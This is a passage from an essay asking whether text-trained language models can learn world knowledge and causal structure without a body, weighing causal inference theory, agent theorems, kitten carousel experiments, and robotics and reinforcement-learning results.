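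Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, makes the narrower claim that a general-purpose network can learn language from a body of text if it has a simple rule for reducing prediction errors and can track associations between distant words. He judges knowledge of a language by how well someone uses it, and gives the example of his five-year-old, who speaks very well but couldn't draw a diagram of a sentence's grammar. He doesn't argue that text stores bodily experience, so he leaves open how much knowledge of the world a model picks up along with the language.

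Writers also leave out what their readers can feel for themselves. The writer of a plumbing manual can just say to tighten a nut until it is snug, because readers will feel when it is tight enough. A text-only model gets the abstract idea of snugness from the manual, but not the feeling by which a plumber knows when to stop.

### Children need far fewer words

A child learns to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of the words that a model needs. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Mahoney estimated that a person hears, reads, speaks and writes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. A leading model's 10 trillion training tokens, at four characters each, come to 40,000 gigabytes, or about 40,000 lifetimes of language. Defenders of the embodied view infer that seeing and handling things must give children much of what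 models have to get from words.

This contrast is smaller if one counts all the sensory input a child receives. Rothschild assumes 100 kilobytes per second for low-quality video. At that rate, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day takes in about 6,000 gigabytes through the eyes by the age of four. The model's 40,000 gigabytes is about seven times as much, rather than 40,000 times. These totals are a crude measure, since most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before.

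Blind children provide a better check, because they hear about as much language as other children but see nothing. Hauptman and colleagues describe Kelli, a blind girl whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s. At four, Kelli knew that color belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive it. She had learned this without sight and without the thousands of lifetimes of text that a language model trains on. But she could touch things, move around and ask questions, and she was born with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts from random parameters. Her case therefore can't show how much of a child's advantage over a network comes from the body.

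The comparison with children doesn't refute the training-objective argument, which is about what training on enough text will produce, not how much text that takes. But it does make models a poor guide to how children learn. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on its memory of a vast amount of text, whereas blind people reasoned from what an object is for. The need for so much text also matters for subjects people have written little about. If a model needs thousands of descriptions where a child needs three attempts, it may never learn how hard to squeeze a ripe peach, even though a few cookbooks mention it.

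## Whether acting on the world teaches what reading cannot

A child who wonders how hard you can squeeze a peach before it bruises can squeeze one and see. To do this, the child needs a body and the ability to intervene, which means changing something on purpose and seeing what follows. Either can exist without the other. A baby strapped into a car seat has a body but can't change the view from the window. A program can intervene without a body, for example by restarting a server and checking whether the website is back online. So if acting teaches something that reading can't, the reason may be the intervention rather than the body.

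### What observation leaves open

Suppose that a factory's log records every minute whether a pump is running (X = 1) and whether a valve is open (Y = 1). Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time:

| | Valve open | Valve shut |
|---|---|---|
| Pump running | 45% | 5% |
| Pump off | 5% | 45% |

Perhaps pressure from the pump pushes the valve open. X is then like a coin toss, and Y copies it with 90% reliability. Or perhaps the valve trips a switch that starts the pump, so that Y is the coin toss and X the copy. Both produce exactly this table. But if an engineer starts the pump by hand, they make different predictions:

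$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if X causes Y} \\ 0.5 & \text{if Y causes X} \end{cases}$$

The "do" means that someone set X to 1 rather than observing it at 1. If the valve's state (Y) causes the pump's state (X), starting the pump by hand has no effect on the valve.

Starting the pump by hand ten times will usually settle whether it opens the valve. If it does, there is a 74% chance of finding the valve open on at least nine of the ten starts. If it doesn't, the chance is about 1%. A longer log won't settle the question, because it only makes the four percentages more exact. A better predictor won't either, because the lowest possible loss is about 1.47 bits per row whether or not the pump opens the valve.

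Extra assumptions can sometimes replace the experiment. For instance, one can infer from measurements of altitude and temperature which causes which by assuming a straight-line relationship with random variation that doesn't follow a bell curve, though these assumptions don't come from the data.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, argued from results of this kind that a machine learning system which only optimises some property of observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions or experiments, whatever its objective.

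### Text reports other people's experiments

Pearl's conclusion would apply to a model that had read only the pump's log. But a model might also read in a maintenance report that the valve opened when someone started the pump by hand, which is the result of an intervention. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data from an experiment don't become observational when someone reads about them in a scientific paper.

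Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text offers this loophole but think a model gains little from it. A scientist can work out from measurements that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can find the same conclusion in an encyclopedia. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer and giving it lowered the loss. They call this reciting, and regard learning from the measurements as closer to understanding. By that standard, most people who know that altitude affects temperature are reciting too, since few of them have measured it themselves.

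Their tests included questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% of these right and GPT-4 got all of them. The researchers had put some of their questions online before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so memory might explain its score. But GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and the researchers don't raise the same doubt about those. GPT-4 couldn't have memorised facts about invented things, so it must have applied a more general rule. If applying such a rule counts as reciting a fact, calling GPT-4 a "parrot" is a weak criticism.

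These questions include the causes, however, so the model only has to combine them. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could discover causes for itself after training only on records of what someone else did. In each episode, five variables influenced one another in a new pattern. The agent had five turns to set variables and watch the effects, and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. It had learned by predicting the actions of an expert doing the same task, which is much like next-token prediction with actions in place of words.

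Variable D never influenced variable E in the training records, but it strongly influenced E in the tests. The agent had to discover this by intervening during the test, because watching the variables was not enough. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices agreed more closely with the best strategy than with simpler ones based on correlations.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters that had trained only on text. In a task described in words, the model had to alter objects and pick them up to find out whether color, shape or texture determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the three features. Chinchilla could find the right answer when the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

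So a learner can pick up from text how to experiment, even though text doesn't contain the results of experiments nobody has run. The evidence comes from small, tidy problems, and the researchers chose the examples in the prompt because they worked well. People also leave many failed attempts out of their writing, and may never have written about this particular pump.

### What a capable agent must have learned

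Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must know about causes to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes. An agent that doesn't have to cope with such a range might need only habits that happen to work.

One of their examples is a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain drug. The doctor knows about the drug but can't experiment on the patients, and has to make good decisions immediately. The theorem concerns an agent that makes good decisions after any such change to any variable in its environment. From its decisions alone, one can reconstruct the causal relationships, and their probabilities, among all the variables that affect how well those decisions turn out.

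The pump shows how decisions can reveal this. Suppose an agent bets on whether the valve is open. It knows that someone has started the pump by hand and that, with probability *q*, someone has also forced the valve shut. If *p* stands for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the valve is open with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, so a good bettor switches from "open" to "shut" when

$$q = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

An agent that switches when *q* reaches 44% bets as if *p* were 0.9, and one that switches as soon as *q* is above zero bets as if *p* were 0.5. The proof relies on finding switching points like these.

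If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes. The theorem also doesn't cover a few finely balanced environments, or any task in which the agent's decision changes the environment it is judged on. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, extends the result to those tasks.

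Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. Each goal may consist of up to *n* steps in order, and the agent must always be at least 1 − *δ* times as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

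$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that a sticky door opens half the time when the agent pushes it. An observer can estimate this probability by giving the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, such as having the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes or more than 30 times, and varying that number. The number at which the agent changes its preference shows roughly how often the door opens. If the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and to within about 0.011 when it can handle goals of 5,001 steps.

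This theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and that its rules don't change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that the conclusion still holds when the agent can't see everything. The assumption that the agent is competent may matter less in practice. In a simulation with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities quite accurately from agents that failed completely at some goals.

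An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model, and the paper proves that its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities, even when they are perfect. Where the theorem applies, it shows only that an agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Neither proof refers to a body or to how the agent acquired its knowledge. An agent that had learned only from books would satisfy the theorems as well as one that had learned by trial and error, if the books contained enough information. That condition matters because, as Richens and Everitt stress, no training can produce a causal model that the training data don't determine. For example, the pump's log alone could not prepare an agent for an engineer who starts the pump by hand, but the log and the maintenance reports together might.

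### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein compared kittens that saw much the same things but differed in whether they controlled what they saw. They raised the kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other around. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow side and a side that looks like a sudden drop. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of doing so.

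In a 1970 follow-up, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second. This makes it unlikely that the riders in the original experiment were simply too frightened or inactive to respond.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the 1963 result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues reared kittens that couldn't walk around but had toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to judge depth. Kittens with nothing interesting to look at did not, so the kittens that rode in the carousel may have lacked a reason to pay attention. Experiments on people wearing prisms that shift what they see also gave mixed results. Held's participants adapted when they walked, but not when they moved themselves in a wheelchair, which suggests that what people learn by acting can be tied to one kind of action. Other laboratories found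 that people could adapt without moving themselves. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

The carousel experiment is therefore weak evidence that thought requires a body. Both kittens had bodies, and the skill tested was judging depth by sight, which is very different from doing algebra or planning a journey. It is better evidence that control over one's own experience can help with learning, and researchers can study that in software.

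In 2021 Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of identical networks. One played Atari video games, and the other learned from exactly the same record of play. The second usually played much worse. A network that plays for itself tries the moves it overrates, and the poor results correct its estimates. A network that learns from someone else's games may never get that correction, because those moves may not appear in the record. Neither network had a body. Lampinen's agent had an easier task because it only had to copy an expert, not work out from the record how good each move was.

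### Two proposals for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human text and ratings can't take a system far beyond what people already know. A rater who judges a cake recipe by reading it will reject a good recipe that looks odd, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it tastes good. Silver and Sutton call the eater's report a grounded reward because it measures the consequence of an action.

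Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that performed at medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks proofs. They also imagine a system trained only on human thought from 1,000 years ago. They argue that it would explain physical events in theistic terms and, without observations of its own, would remain an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

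Not every advance needs new observations. Astronomers had published the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it with his theory of gravity in 1915. But they then had to observe an eclipse to test another of the theory's predictions, so new observations mattered more for checking the theory than for coming up with it.

Grounded rewards also have drawbacks. A program can check a proof in seconds, but a health assistant may have to wait years to learn whether its advice prevented a heart attack. If it uses resting heart rate as a substitute, it may learn to improve only that number. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting which measurements the system uses based on what users say they want, but this brings back some of the weaknesses of human ratings.

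"Welcome to the Era of Experience" concedes a good deal to the training-objective argument about human-level ability. It accepts that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human capabilities "to a competent level", and objects mainly to the idea that imitation can go further. It also doesn't require a body, since it counts running code and operating a telescope through a computer as experience.

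LeCun wants machines to learn a world model largely by watching. In a 2022 paper, he proposed a system that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, so it can ignore details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The system plans by comparing the predicted results of different actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that a world model need only capture what matters for its purpose.

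V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, follows this plan. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then control arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. People had steered the arms in the recordings, so the model learned from others' interventions, much as Lampinen's agent did.

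This is good evidence that watching can provide most of what a simple physical task requires. It doesn't show that a language model lacks a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that any sufficiently general agent has one, whether or not its designers put it there. They take this as a reason to build world models deliberately, since a general agent can't avoid learning one. A design like LeCun's doesn't guarantee success either. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* cites a paper on when LeJEPA, a later design in the same family, learns a world model at all.

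### Robots, simulators and software

Robots provide the most direct test of what text and pictures can contribute to physical skill. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on text and images from the web and training it further on records of robot movements. In situations it had not met in training, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the same web training. But its developers reported that the web data had not taught it any new movements, and that it could only apply movements it already knew to unfamiliar objects.

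The embodied view would predict roughly this division for a plumber who has only read the manual. But a learner could gain the missing knowledge without having a body of its own. Robots have learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube by practising with a simulated hand. This works because the simulator's designers have already written enough physics into it. To simulate squeezing peaches, someone would first have to measure how peaches bruise.

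A coding agent can act on real software. It can change one line, run the program and see whether the error disappears, which is an intervention in the same sense as starting the pump. Developers increasingly train models on this kind of feedback. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them, although it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess and Go without any human text by playing against itself, and it discovered strategies that changed how people play. But Silver and Sutton acknowledge that similar systems never moved from closed problems with a clear score to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Language models covered far more subjects because they started from human text.

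These successes are evidence for the value of feedback and against the claim that competence requires a body. A defender of the embodied view might answer that a coding agent has a body of sorts, made up of the commands it can give and the error messages it gets back. But developers can give any language model that kind of body by connecting it to a computer, so the view would then be an objection only to leaving language models unconnected.
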